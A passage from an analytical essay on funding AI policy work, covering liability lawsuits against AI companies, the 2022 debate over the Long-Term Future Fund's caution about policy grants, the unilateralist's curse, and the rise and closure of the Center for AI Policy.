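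Weil similarly concludes that, under his own proposal, the first liability cases won't get through the courts soon enough to influence developers if AI improves very suddenly. He therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since companies will change their behaviour as soon as they expect to be liable.

Courts can apply tort law to a new technology before legislatures act, and people have begun suing AI companies under it. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI denies negligence and says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan lists several similar suits from later that year. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts judge negligence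 by what counts as reasonable practice. If so, a safety standard that companies write this year could soon help decide a case.

Donors don't need to fund most injury claims, since lawyers often take them for a share of the damages. Donors could help more by paying for independent technical experts, whom Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to have trouble finding.

Even quick legal work needs some preparation. Weil could respond in time to the draft from California's working group because he had already studied how liability and insurance fit together, and had circulated his paper 15 months earlier. LawAI likewise tries to start research before a subject becomes popular, because chances to change a law can appear and disappear without warning. Donors therefore have a good reason to keep a few specialists employed between bills, even if they think AI could become dangerous within five years.

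## The risk that policy projects do harm

A donor can accept that policy work sometimes helps and that capable people want to do it, yet refuse to fund a project because it might do more harm than good. In August 2022, Sam Hilton, who had run the parliamentary group in London, argued about this risk with managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fund has since closed, but every funder who hears from a new policy group still has to decide whether to take that risk.

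### Hilton's complaint

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Hilton argued that the fund almost never paid for new policy projects, although it invited applications for them. Its public reports showed one grant for influencing policy, made to Hilton in 2019 for an existing project, and the fund had told him of at least one more. He knew of five unsuccessful applications. One came from someone at an established think tank, three from groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. All five looked competent to him, and one later got money from FTX.

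Some applicants had also told him that the fund said their project carried high risks, which it couldn't specify. Others said the fund told them that an anonymous person had vetoed their project, or that it worried they might succeed and then be hard to shut down if it changed its mind.

Hilton called his evidence circumstantial. Five rejections mean little without the fund's usual acceptance rate for comparison. If the fund accepted one application in five, there would be a 33 percent chance of five applications all failing. According to Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, the public reports also undercounted policy grants, because nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write about them. But staff had told Hilton that they held policy work to a higher bar, and Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed this in her reply.

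### A higher bar for dealing with policymakers

The fund regularly paid for policy research, including work at GovAI and by doctoral students. Bergal had a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers, and she thought that was right. The fund still occasionally backed new projects of this kind, which received two of the three such grants she could remember from the previous year.

She was more likely to fund senior applicants, though she didn't require the 20 years of experience that Hilton suspected funders wanted. New organisations also faced a higher bar than one-off projects, because they tend to keep operating even if the fund later decides they aren't worth supporting. When a policy application was close to the bar, she relied heavily on people already working in policy. They knew things she didn't, and since a badly run project could damage their work, she thought they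 had a legitimate stake in the decision. Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he broadly agreed with her and disagreed with Hilton, which suggests Open Philanthropy was similarly cautious.

Hilton agreed that caution mattered and credited it with much of effective altruism's success, but he disagreed about how to be cautious. He would look at the kind of project and its plan for managing risks rather than at seniority, since senior people often bring political baggage and junior people attract less attention. He also thought a grant could make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications person. A funder worried about clumsy messaging could therefore offer more money on condition that the group hires one.

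### Four ways to do damage

Bergal listed four harms that a project might cause by dealing with policymakers. Ian David Moss, a commenter who said he was reasonably familiar with how at least three effective altruist grantmakers worked, thought funders exaggerated such harms. He limited his argument to Western democracies.

A group might push for a policy that turns out to be harmful. Moss replied that lobbyists, think tanks, journalists and officials are all trying to influence the same decisions, so a newcomer must persuade many people with different aims to get a policy adopted. This process often weakens good proposals but also exposes flaws in bad ones. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to a harmful policy, since only an unusually successful group would get its proposals adopted.

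Moss's argument applies to expected benefit as well as expected harm. A group that gets one in twenty of its proposals into law will rarely do damage, but it will also rarely achieve anything. The legislative process is reassuring only if it stops bad proposals more often than good ones. AI companies have a strong reason to look for flaws in a safety bill, but they have as much reason to remove a costly rule that works. For example, late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty by 90 percent, which made the bill easier for companies to accept but not necessarily better.

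A project might also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely to do this than ordinary policy work. His test case was the campaign of Carrick Flynn, who had just run for Congress on effective altruist themes with the support of two of the largest Democratic donors. Moss considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the community had ever done, yet it hadn't noticeably politicised concern for the long-term future. He acknowledged that Flynn had lost in the primary, before many Republicans had reason to notice him. Bergal accepted that most grants wouldn't make AI safety partisan. The political backlash of 2026 tests Moss's optimism more severely than one lost primary, but it mainly concerns election spending, so it supports his distinction between campaigns and other policy work.

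Bergal's third worry was that policymakers would come to see people who care about the long-term future as unrealistic, incompetent or unpleasant to work with. Moss answered that someone with those faults wouldn't get far enough to do much harm. He also thought that press coverage and the movement's allies, including several billionaires, would influence policymakers' opinions more than any small project. Bergal disagreed more strongly here. She wrote that people who want to meet policymakers often manage to, and that they leave an impression whether or not their proposal makes any progress.

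Her argument is better, because a failed meeting is the kind that leaves a bad impression. Moss was right that larger events can matter more, though not in the way he expected. Three months later FTX went bankrupt, and one of the movement's most prominent billionaire allies became a serious embarrassment to it. A small policy group could not have prevented that. A funder should therefore compare the harm from an awkward new group with whatever else is already shaping the movement's reputation.

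The last harm on the list was that a weak project could crowd out a better one. Moss replied that no single organisation can control access to a government, which has many officials and many ways to reach them. But Bergal was thinking mainly of other people in the movement, who might assume that someone was already doing the work or feel awkward about competing with an existing group. She had seen this happen to other effective altruist projects, and agreed that it wasn't specific to policy.

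Hilton's own parliamentary group shows how this could happen. After he left, the group turned towards defence and Ukraine but kept the name "Future Generations". Anyone who wanted to start a similar group in those years might reasonably have thought Parliament already had one. A funder can reduce this risk by making a first grant for a fixed period and announcing that it welcomes competing applications, though a short grant makes it harder to hire experienced staff.

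By the end of the exchange, Bergal and Moss mainly disagreed about how much good the projects could do. Bergal didn't remember rejecting any project that seemed to have huge potential benefits. Typically, the group's policy requests didn't look very good, and something about the people or the plan also worried her. If she was right, fear of harm wasn't keeping out many valuable projects. However, outsiders can't check this because the applications were confidential, and Hilton disputed her judgement of the policy requests.

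### Allies in government

Habryka also objected to plans to get the movement's own people into government. He thought this kind of power-seeking was somewhat uncooperative and damaged how the community reasons. He didn't explain either point at length. He may have meant that officials are supposed to serve the public, so a movement that treats them as its agents takes an unfair advantage. People who hope for such jobs may also become reluctant to voice unpopular opinions.

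He even took policy applicants' frequent requests for secrecy as some evidence that their projects were adversarial. That evidence is weak, because applicants also have innocent reasons to avoid publicity, but secrecy makes it harder for a funder to show that a project is cooperative.

Hilton replied that neither his own application nor any other he knew of had proposed anything like this. Habryka apologised for giving that impression and said he had been describing his general doubts about policy work. Bergal added that Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the fund's policy grants, so his objection probably explains few of its rejections.

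The fund had itself paid for a post inside government. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report describes a $60,000 grant to HIPE, an organisation that helps British civil servants have high-impact careers, for which Hilton had applied on HIPE's behalf. The money went towards a full-time staff member for two years, and the Cabinet Office, a central government department, would provide desk space and cover some of the overheads. It's hard to call this arrangement uncooperative, because the department had agreed to host the staff member. Habryka's objection is much stronger against a plan that relies on officials hiding whom they answer to.

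### Weighing harm against the alternatives

A funder should pay for a project when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm plus the expected value of the best other grant the same money could fund. The project's benefit and harm are both relative to what would happen without it.

Suppose a policy group asks for $100,000. Its project has an expected benefit of 30 units and an expected harm of 10, while the best alternative grant would produce 15. The funder should pay, because 30 is more than the harm and the forgone benefit combined, which is 25. If the expected harm were 18, that total would be 33 and the funder should refuse, even though the project would still do more good than harm. A rejected applicant therefore can't infer that the funder considers the project harmful. Linch, who was one of the LTFF's managers, confirms in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist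 grantmaking* (2023) that when the fund rejected projects of any kind, the usual reason was that the expected results didn't justify the cost.

Moss complained that funders almost never assess the risk of not acting. If a safety group doesn't get a policymaker's attention, someone with worse ideas may get it. Hilton similarly thought that funders could miss brief opportunities, such as the one created by COVID-19. Under the rule, reducing this risk counts as part of a project's benefit. Suppose that without the group there is a 20 percent chance that a committee will drop a safeguard, which would lose 50 units of value, and that the group would halve that chance. This adds 5 units to the benefit, raising it from 30 to 35, so the project with 18 units of expected harm now qualifies. The funder shouldn't also add a penalty for refusing, since that would count the lost opportunity twice.

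Comparing the project with what would happen anyway can also weaken the case for it. If there is a 50 percent chance that another funder would pay for the same work, the expected benefit and harm of funding it are both halved. The project's 30 units of benefit and 10 of harm fall to 15 and 5, a net gain of 10, which is less than the 15 available elsewhere.

Moss accepted that the LTFF couldn't be expected to do a full calculation for every application, and he agreed that it made sense to judge policy projects mainly by their potential benefits. But he objected to replacing the calculation with an extreme form of the precautionary principle. How much caution is worthwhile depends on how large the worst failures are compared with the best successes. Under Linch's post, a commenter from Manifund gave two hypothetical sets of 100 grants. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four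 do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each.

Funding everything produces 600 units in the first set and loses 1,000 in the second. If careful screening removes every harmful project but also has a 50 percent chance of removing each excellent one, the expected total becomes 500 units in the first set, slightly worse than funding everything, and 1,000 in the second, which is 2,000 better. The commenter guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often don't look especially promising at first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, was more worried about harm, because an investor in a start-up can lose only the money invested, while a donor who pays a combative, unconvincing person to do outreach can lose much more. Nobody in the discussion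 had data showing which set more closely resembled real policy grants.

### Advisers who can veto

In the 2022 exchange, Hilton suggested another way funders could be too cautious. A fund manager who doesn't know much about policy might ask several outside experts about a risky application and reject it if any of them objects. If the experts object to different things, satisfying all of them can be much harder than satisfying any one. Hilton had heard this idea from someone in policy and didn't know whether any fund worked this way.

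If each adviser rejects 40 percent of projects, a single adviser lets 60 percent through. If the advisers judge independently, two will both approve 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), and three will all approve 21.6 percent. These figures can be very different if the advisers' judgements are related.

| Advisers with a veto | Projects that pass if they disagree as much as possible | If they judge independently | If they always agree |
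|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 21.6% | 60% |

Habryka replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts. Its managers generally funded a project if at least one of them was excited about it, and they needed a strong reason to veto a colleague's choice. But he said a negative opinion from an outside expert on policy or biosecurity usually ended an application. On reflection, he thought the fund seemed to ask more experts about policy grants than about other grants, so the effect Hilton feared might exist to some degree. That effect is already large with two independent advisers in the example.

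The advisers probably weren't independent. People who work in the same field often share information and assumptions, which moves the result towards the right-hand column of the table. A second adviser then blocks few additional projects, but the second opinion is also less informative. If both advisers dislike a group because they heard the same rumour, the second objection gives the funder no new evidence.

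But Bergal found that policy people disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good. Habryka had noticed that most people were pessimistic about most kinds of policy work and optimistic about one particular kind. If each adviser favours a different kind, the result moves towards the left-hand column, and three advisers could block everything. A funder can estimate the effect from its own records by comparing how many projects each adviser rejected with how many all of them approved. It can also require approval from only a majority of advisers. If three independent advisers each reject 40 percent of projects, about 65 percent get approval from at least two of them.

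### The unilateralist's curse

The best argument for a higher bar is more general than Bergal's list of harms and comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider cases in which several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. If the action is harmful, a single person who misjudges it can cause the harm. The more people are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

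One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. Each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly estimating that it is positive. If *p* is that chance and *N* people can act independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. It is 29 percent for two people, about 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten.

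The same reasoning applies to funders. If four funders independently consider a harmful policy project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is much higher than the chance that a given funder would. FTX later funded one of the groups that Hilton saw the LTFF reject. The project may have been bad and found its most optimistic funder, or it may have been good and the LTFF was wrong to reject it. We can't tell which from the grant alone.

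Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, a funder can consider how good a project would probably be if no other funder approved it. They work through a case where true values also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 if four people can act. A grant that only one funder likes is probably worse than that funder thinks, so funders have a reason to demand an extra margin even after subtracting the expected harm.

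Funders don't have to refuse every controversial project to avoid the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects any group of agents, however they make decisions. Funders who know about the curse can allow for it when they assess a project, and a project that still looks good enough is worth funding.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone in a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. A good project then fails if a single person underestimates it. The paper's model can be used to compare three ways for three people to decide, with a bad project worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

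| Decision rule for three people | Chance that the bad project goes ahead | Chance that the good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can approve it | 40% | 0.4% |
| A majority decides | 7% | 7% |
| Any one can veto it | 0.4% | 40% |

Independent funders resemble the first row, and a fund that lets its outside advisers veto applications resembles the last. The same project can face both situations if each funder has its own vetoes. Majority voting, one remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, lets through many more good projects than a veto does and still stops most bad ones. Sharing information can also help, though it may make the funders' errors more similar. A veto is better only when the bad project would do far more harm than the good one would do good.

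The curse supports Bergal's worries about reputation and occupied space much more than her worry about harmful laws. A small group can alienate an official or discourage a competitor without anyone else's approval. But to pass a law, as Moss pointed out, it has to persuade many other people, so a legislature already works more like the second row than the first.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a further objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Many other advances also began with someone who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the discouragement. *The Unilateralist’s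 “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a much more serious problem for the theory.

Funders have less reason to worry about the curse if they are already cautious. A fund that has raised its bar for policy grants, prefers senior applicants and usually defers to an expert who opposes a grant has already corrected for the curse to some extent, perhaps too much. A wealthy donor who funds unfamiliar groups alone has more reason to worry. According to Linch, another LTFF manager spoke to several donors who had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would, and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of them.

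Such donors should find out why other funders said no, although the reasons may be confidential. If a fund rejected a project only because it thought its other options were more useful, a donor with different options might reasonably fund it. Evidence that the applicant had faked data should matter to any funder. Donors should give less weight to vague doubts. Linch once tried to investigate minor concerns about an applicant, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

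## Research or advocacy, and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

Donors who accept the risks of policy work still have to choose between funding research on rules and funding advocacy for them. The most detailed argument for funding advocacy is *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts by Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025. Green-Lowe knew the field from the inside, but he wrote the posts that year while CAIP was running out of money, and he badly needed donors to agree with him.

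### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles, and sorted people mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did.

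He left out technical researchers, government employees, most students, professors with no tie to a policy group, people who want AI companies to make every decision alone, and organisations devoted to recruitment, fundraising or conferences. Three more exclusions noticeably affect the ratio: Epoch AI's 22 staff, 64 research posts at three organisations he placed in Britain (GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk), and CAIP's own ten employees, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

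The ratio of researchers to advocates falls to 3.1 if all of CAIP's staff count as advocates. It rises to 5.2 if CAIP stays excluded and Epoch and the British posts count as research.

Job titles are a crude guide, however, because many think tank analysts also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend 10 percent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That gives roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one. The 10 percent is a guess, though, and if the true share were 30 percent, the ratio would be about 1.6 to one.

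Green-Lowe hasn't published the list, so readers can't check his classifications. Some organisations that work on AI risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. Green-Lowe thought this discretion was misguided, but he didn't want a quarrel about names to distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people who gave their real name and explained their objection. A sceptic could also compile their own list, since his took only a few hours to make from public information.

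Some of the imbalance has a legal cause. According to the former CAIP employee who estimated advocacy's share of funding, many donor-advised funds, foundations and corporate matching schemes can't give to 501(c)(4) groups, so about 38 percent of American giving is unavailable to those groups. A funder who values advocacy more than research could still have money that can only go to charities.

### The argument for more advocates

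Green-Lowe thinks good technical ideas mostly spread by themselves, because engineers want AI that follows instructions reliably and will adopt a safety method once it is affordable. He doesn't expect policy ideas to spread this way, because companies that would lose from a rule fight it and legislators' staff barely have time to read about it.

He estimates that a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. With 20 topics in an area and 25 proposals on each topic, that leaves one hour a year per proposal, which interruptions may cut to 20 or 30 minutes. These are invented round numbers, but CAIP's meetings supported the general point. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and in April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material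 explaining what a data centre is.

More research won't help an aide who hasn't heard of the problem. Green-Lowe therefore treats research as support for the central task of persuading officials, and argues that support staff shouldn't outnumber the people they support. He compares this to construction, where a crew of 1,000 should have a full-time surveyor because a better layout helps everyone else build, but two friends building a house would be foolish to have one of them only survey.

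The problem gets worse when support staff mainly help other support staff. Legislators can change a company's incentives directly by passing a law. Advocates persuade the legislators, drafters write bills for the advocates, and other researchers comment on the drafts or supply the commentators with general concepts. If one of these roles is unfilled, all the work that feeds into it is wasted. Green-Lowe wants 10 or 20 percent of the field to draft policies and most of the rest to advocate for them. He lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail.

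More people can use a piece of research than the building-site comparison implies. A surveyor's plan helps one crew, while officials, judges, companies and legislators in other states can all read the same article. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold sent their comments on insurance directly to California's expert group, without going through an advocate. But a paper that names no law or decision-maker is unlikely to reach such readers, and Green-Lowe found many papers of that kind.

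CAIP didn't follow a strict version of the rule either. Green-Lowe wrote that it had two lobbyists covering all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. He defended the other eight posts by saying the lobbyists needed support from policy experts, organisers, a communications director and managers. He would count several of these people as advocates. Still, if two lobbyists need that much support, no general rule can set the right size for a support team, because it depends on the job.

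### What the formula can and cannot show

Green-Lowe also expresses the expected value of the field's policy work as roughly *Q* × *P*, where *Q* is the quality of its ideas and *P* is the power of its advocacy. If *P* is close to zero, excellent ideas achieve almost nothing. Powerful advocacy also achieves almost nothing if *Q* is close to zero, so the formula alone doesn't favour research or advocacy.

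Deriving a staffing ratio from it requires an assumption about how staff produce quality and power. Suppose, for illustration, that *Q* is proportional to the number of researchers and *P* to the number of advocates. Green-Lowe's count of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates gives a product of about 11,289. Splitting the same 258.25 people evenly would give about 16,673, which is 48 percent higher.

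But research may count for more. If *Q* grows as *R*<sup>*a*</sup> and *P* as *A*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *R* and *A* are the numbers of researchers and advocates, the product is highest when *R* : *A* equals *a* : *b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the best ratio is three researchers to one advocate, and adding 1 percent to the research staff raises the product about three times as much as adding 1 percent to the advocates.

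| Relative importance | Best ratio of researchers to advocates | Effect of changing from 3.6 to 1 to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates count twice as much | 1 to 2 | +242% |
| Both count equally | 1 to 1 | +48% |
| Researchers count twice as much | 2 to 1 | −6% |
| Researchers count three times as much | 3 to 1 | −40% |

Someone who thinks the current ratio is about right can therefore accept the formula and simply disagree about the exponents, which nobody has measured.

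The even split also assumes that researchers would make good advocates. About 73 of them would have to change jobs, and Green-Lowe himself says that the best advocates tend to be extroverts, unlike most people who choose research. If each of the 73 were half as effective as an existing advocate, the gain would fall from 48 percent to 6 percent. Moving about 45 people, the best number under that assumption, would gain only 9 percent. Funders could avoid some of this loss by hiring experienced lobbyists instead of retraining researchers, though lobbyists may cost more.

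A more serious difficulty is that *Q* can be negative. If a policy is harmful, stronger advocacy for it does more harm. Green-Lowe sets this aside because he believes almost any AI governance policy would improve on the status quo. That belief is easier to defend for audits than for licences, and a donor who shares Luke Muehlhauser's doubts about which policies help can't rely on it.

The best reply on Green-Lowe's side is that research accumulates. An article from 2021 is still available in 2026, while an advocate has to start again whenever an aide leaves or an election changes a committee. The current number of researchers may therefore understate how much research is already available. Green-Lowe argued in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that the early research needed to found the field was complete. Some research does go out of date, however, especially if it depends on what current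 models can do.

### What commenters said

One commenter offered *AI 2027* as a counterexample. This widely read scenario, published in 2025, describes AI progress running out of control within a few years, and its readers included Vice President JD Vance. Most of the work behind it was research, which the commenter thought was essential to its success. The commenter added that good research can persuade eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who may have more influence than many professional advocates.

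Green-Lowe replied that *AI 2027* was really an advocacy document. It tells a story with a good and a bad ending and leaves most of the supporting research for readers who want to check it. He agreed that Bengio's support was valuable but expected the tenth famous scientist's support to add much less than the first's. He suggested that anyone who wanted to recruit the next Bengio should list a few candidates, ask what they were unsure about, and research those questions.

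Another participant pointed out that a vice president can read something without changing any decision because of it, and wanted the scenario's authors to spend their next hours meeting officials. But the participant also observed that ordinary lobbyists struggle when an aide asks why engineers can't just program in the right goals, and that years of study had prepared the authors to answer. On this view, research and advocacy aren't always separate jobs, and a count that classifies each person as either a researcher or an advocate will miss some of the most useful people.

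A reader thought it natural for a field to propose far more policies than anyone writes up. Green-Lowe accepted having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafts, since an idea should take much less work than a bill. He thought nobody in the field had the job of comparing the ideas, choosing a few and taking them to Congress.

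### What CAIP wanted

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer, and said CAIP's first funding came from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. As a 501(c)(4) group, CAIP could endorse candidates as well as lobby.

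The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to pass laws that would make developers less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. It concentrated on Congress because federal law can override state law. Congress also seldom repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Joe Biden's order on AI. The drawback was that Congress seldom passes new laws.

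CAIP's model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first appeared in April 2024. It would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and created a small federal office able to block a release if an audit was inadequate. Large data centres would have had to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The bill would also have let groups of victims sue after a disaster that caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and given the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping control. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans.

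The bill did not include a moratorium. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would protect people better if governments could enact and enforce it, but congressional aides responded to the idea with blank stares and ended the meeting, though they were willing to discuss audits. He also argued that a government can't enforce a pause until it knows who owns the chips, so the reporting rules would be useful preparation even for people who wanted stricter measures.

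### What CAIP achieved

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and organised 20 events, and journalists had quoted or featured it 46 times. It had averaged about six full-time staff. At its demonstration day in February 2025, 14 university teams showed aides examples of AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster attended for half an hour.

These figures measure effort, and they can suggest more contact with Congress than CAIP had. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over nearly two years is only enough to meet about 50 people that often. CAIP presumably held meetings more often as its staff grew, but it can't have had regular contact with most of Congress throughout the period.

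The best evidence of CAIP's influence is that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. CAIP said the edits would have strengthened a safety office, protected safety officials' financial independence, or given new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

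CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. CAIP also pointed to a letter that Representative Tom Kean Jr., one of two candidates it endorsed, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security promises. The letter's language resembled CAIP's questionnaire for candidates, which may reflect CAIP's influence, but Kean had already pledged to promote AI safety and might have written a similar letter anyway.

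In 2025 ten staff cost at least $1.6 million a year. At that rate, six staff would have cost roughly $1.9 million over two years, or $4,700 per meeting and $640,000 per accepted edit. The real figures were probably lower, because the first team members were volunteers. Whether $640,000 is expensive depends on whether the edits survive in later bills, which nobody outside the offices can tell.

A former CAIP employee said of its impact that "we don't really know", which is a fair summary. The group had been building relationships so that it would be ready when Congress suddenly wanted an AI law, perhaps after a disaster. Green-Lowe believed the movement had wasted one such opportunity in 2023 because it had neither a bill nor lobbyists ready. Preparing in this way is reasonable, but until the opportunity comes, a group doing so can look the same as one that is achieving nothing.

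### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's salary took about one hour. He therefore expanded the team, which reached ten people in January 2025.

Then funding fell by more than half. In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had unsuccessfully sought money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Someone from Manifund replied that Manifund hadn't spoken with CAIP before and was generally happy to pass grants on to it, so Manifund may not belong on that list.

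Green-Lowe hoped for money from five other sources, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but none of it was certain and most would arrive too late. He appealed to the public for donations when the center had about a month of funding left. One reader donated $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. Another would have preferred a pact in which donors paid only if enough others joined, because a small gift would do little if the center closed anyway.

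The appeal didn't raise enough. The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff.

### Why did it close?

The former employee gave three possible explanations for CAIP's lack of money: CAIP wasn't effective enough, funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, or funders were biased towards research. The former employee thought the truth was a mixture, and gave more weight to CAIP's failings after talking to people who knew the funders.

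#### CAIP's own mistakes

Several people told the former employee that CAIP had hired too quickly. Some employees didn't suit their jobs, and the team lacked technical expertise. Restructuring helped only partly. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early.

Green-Lowe's account is compatible with this criticism. He wrote that in 2024 he was hiring people as quickly as he could find good candidates, and that when CAIP tried offering lower salaries that year, the applicants had serious and obvious problems. He was also managing the staff, drafting legislation and, until October 2024, writing all the grant applications.

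Larsen, the first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that CAIP could succeed before superhuman AI arrived, and preferred research and writing. A commenter suspected that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost confidence when he left. Green-Lowe agreed, and complained that funders had given far too much weight to one man's change of mind. He had a point, but donors who decide within half an hour to give large sums are mostly relying on reputation already.

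#### A high bar for advocacy

The former employee accepted that lobbying can do harm and deserves closer scrutiny than research, but thought funders had taken this too far. CAIP had courted both parties to reduce the danger of making AI safety partisan. Foster went to other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration day. One congressman isn't much evidence, but this is an example of interest growing with contact, contrary to the worry that one group uses up the time officials have for a subject. Nobody who discussed the closure with the former employee claimed that CAIP had done more harm than good.

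Green-Lowe reported that at least one major donor also judged groups by how much good their preferred law would do and how close they had come to passing it. He thought CAIP should do well by that measure because its bill, though less likely to pass than other groups' proposals, would achieve much more if passed.

The result is hard to establish because it depends on very small probabilities. Suppose an ambitious law would do 1,000 units of good and a modest one 10. A campaign for the modest law with a 50 percent chance of success has an expected value of 5 units. A campaign for the ambitious law has an expected value of 10 units if its chance is 1 percent, but only 1 unit if its chance is 0.1 percent. Nobody can tell from two years of friendly meetings which of those chances is right.

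#### Bias among funders

The former employee also suspected that funders favour familiar kinds of work. More than ten programmes trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them to go directly into advocacy. When evaluating grants, grantmakers tended to reward quick, concrete results, and most of them had a research background.

Some commenters suggested that financial interests had biased funders, noting that several large funders have investments in AI companies or ties to people who do. The former employee doubted that profit was the motive, and thought some funders had more faith in the companies. Jaan Tallinn's funding of CAIP fits poorly with the commenters' theory, since he was an early investor in Anthropic.

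The timing is hard to explain by either bias or a high bar for funding. Funders had much the same backgrounds in 2024, when CAIP raised money easily, as in 2025, when it couldn't. Other advocacy groups also kept receiving grants. Encode had money from the Future of Life Institute and SFF, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wider range of AI issues. The sharp fall in CAIP's income must have a cause specific to CAIP or to ambitious federal bills like its own.

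CAIP's loss of reputation probably led to its closure because funders were generally reluctant to support advocacy. A research group that loses its reputation with one funder can try many others, but CAIP depended on the few donors willing to fund a lobbying group. One of them, SFF, had recently announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations.

### What the funders have said

None of the funders on Green-Lowe's list gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. He said he would probably have accepted their judgement if anyone had named an official whom CAIP had offended or explained why its proposals were unrealistic.

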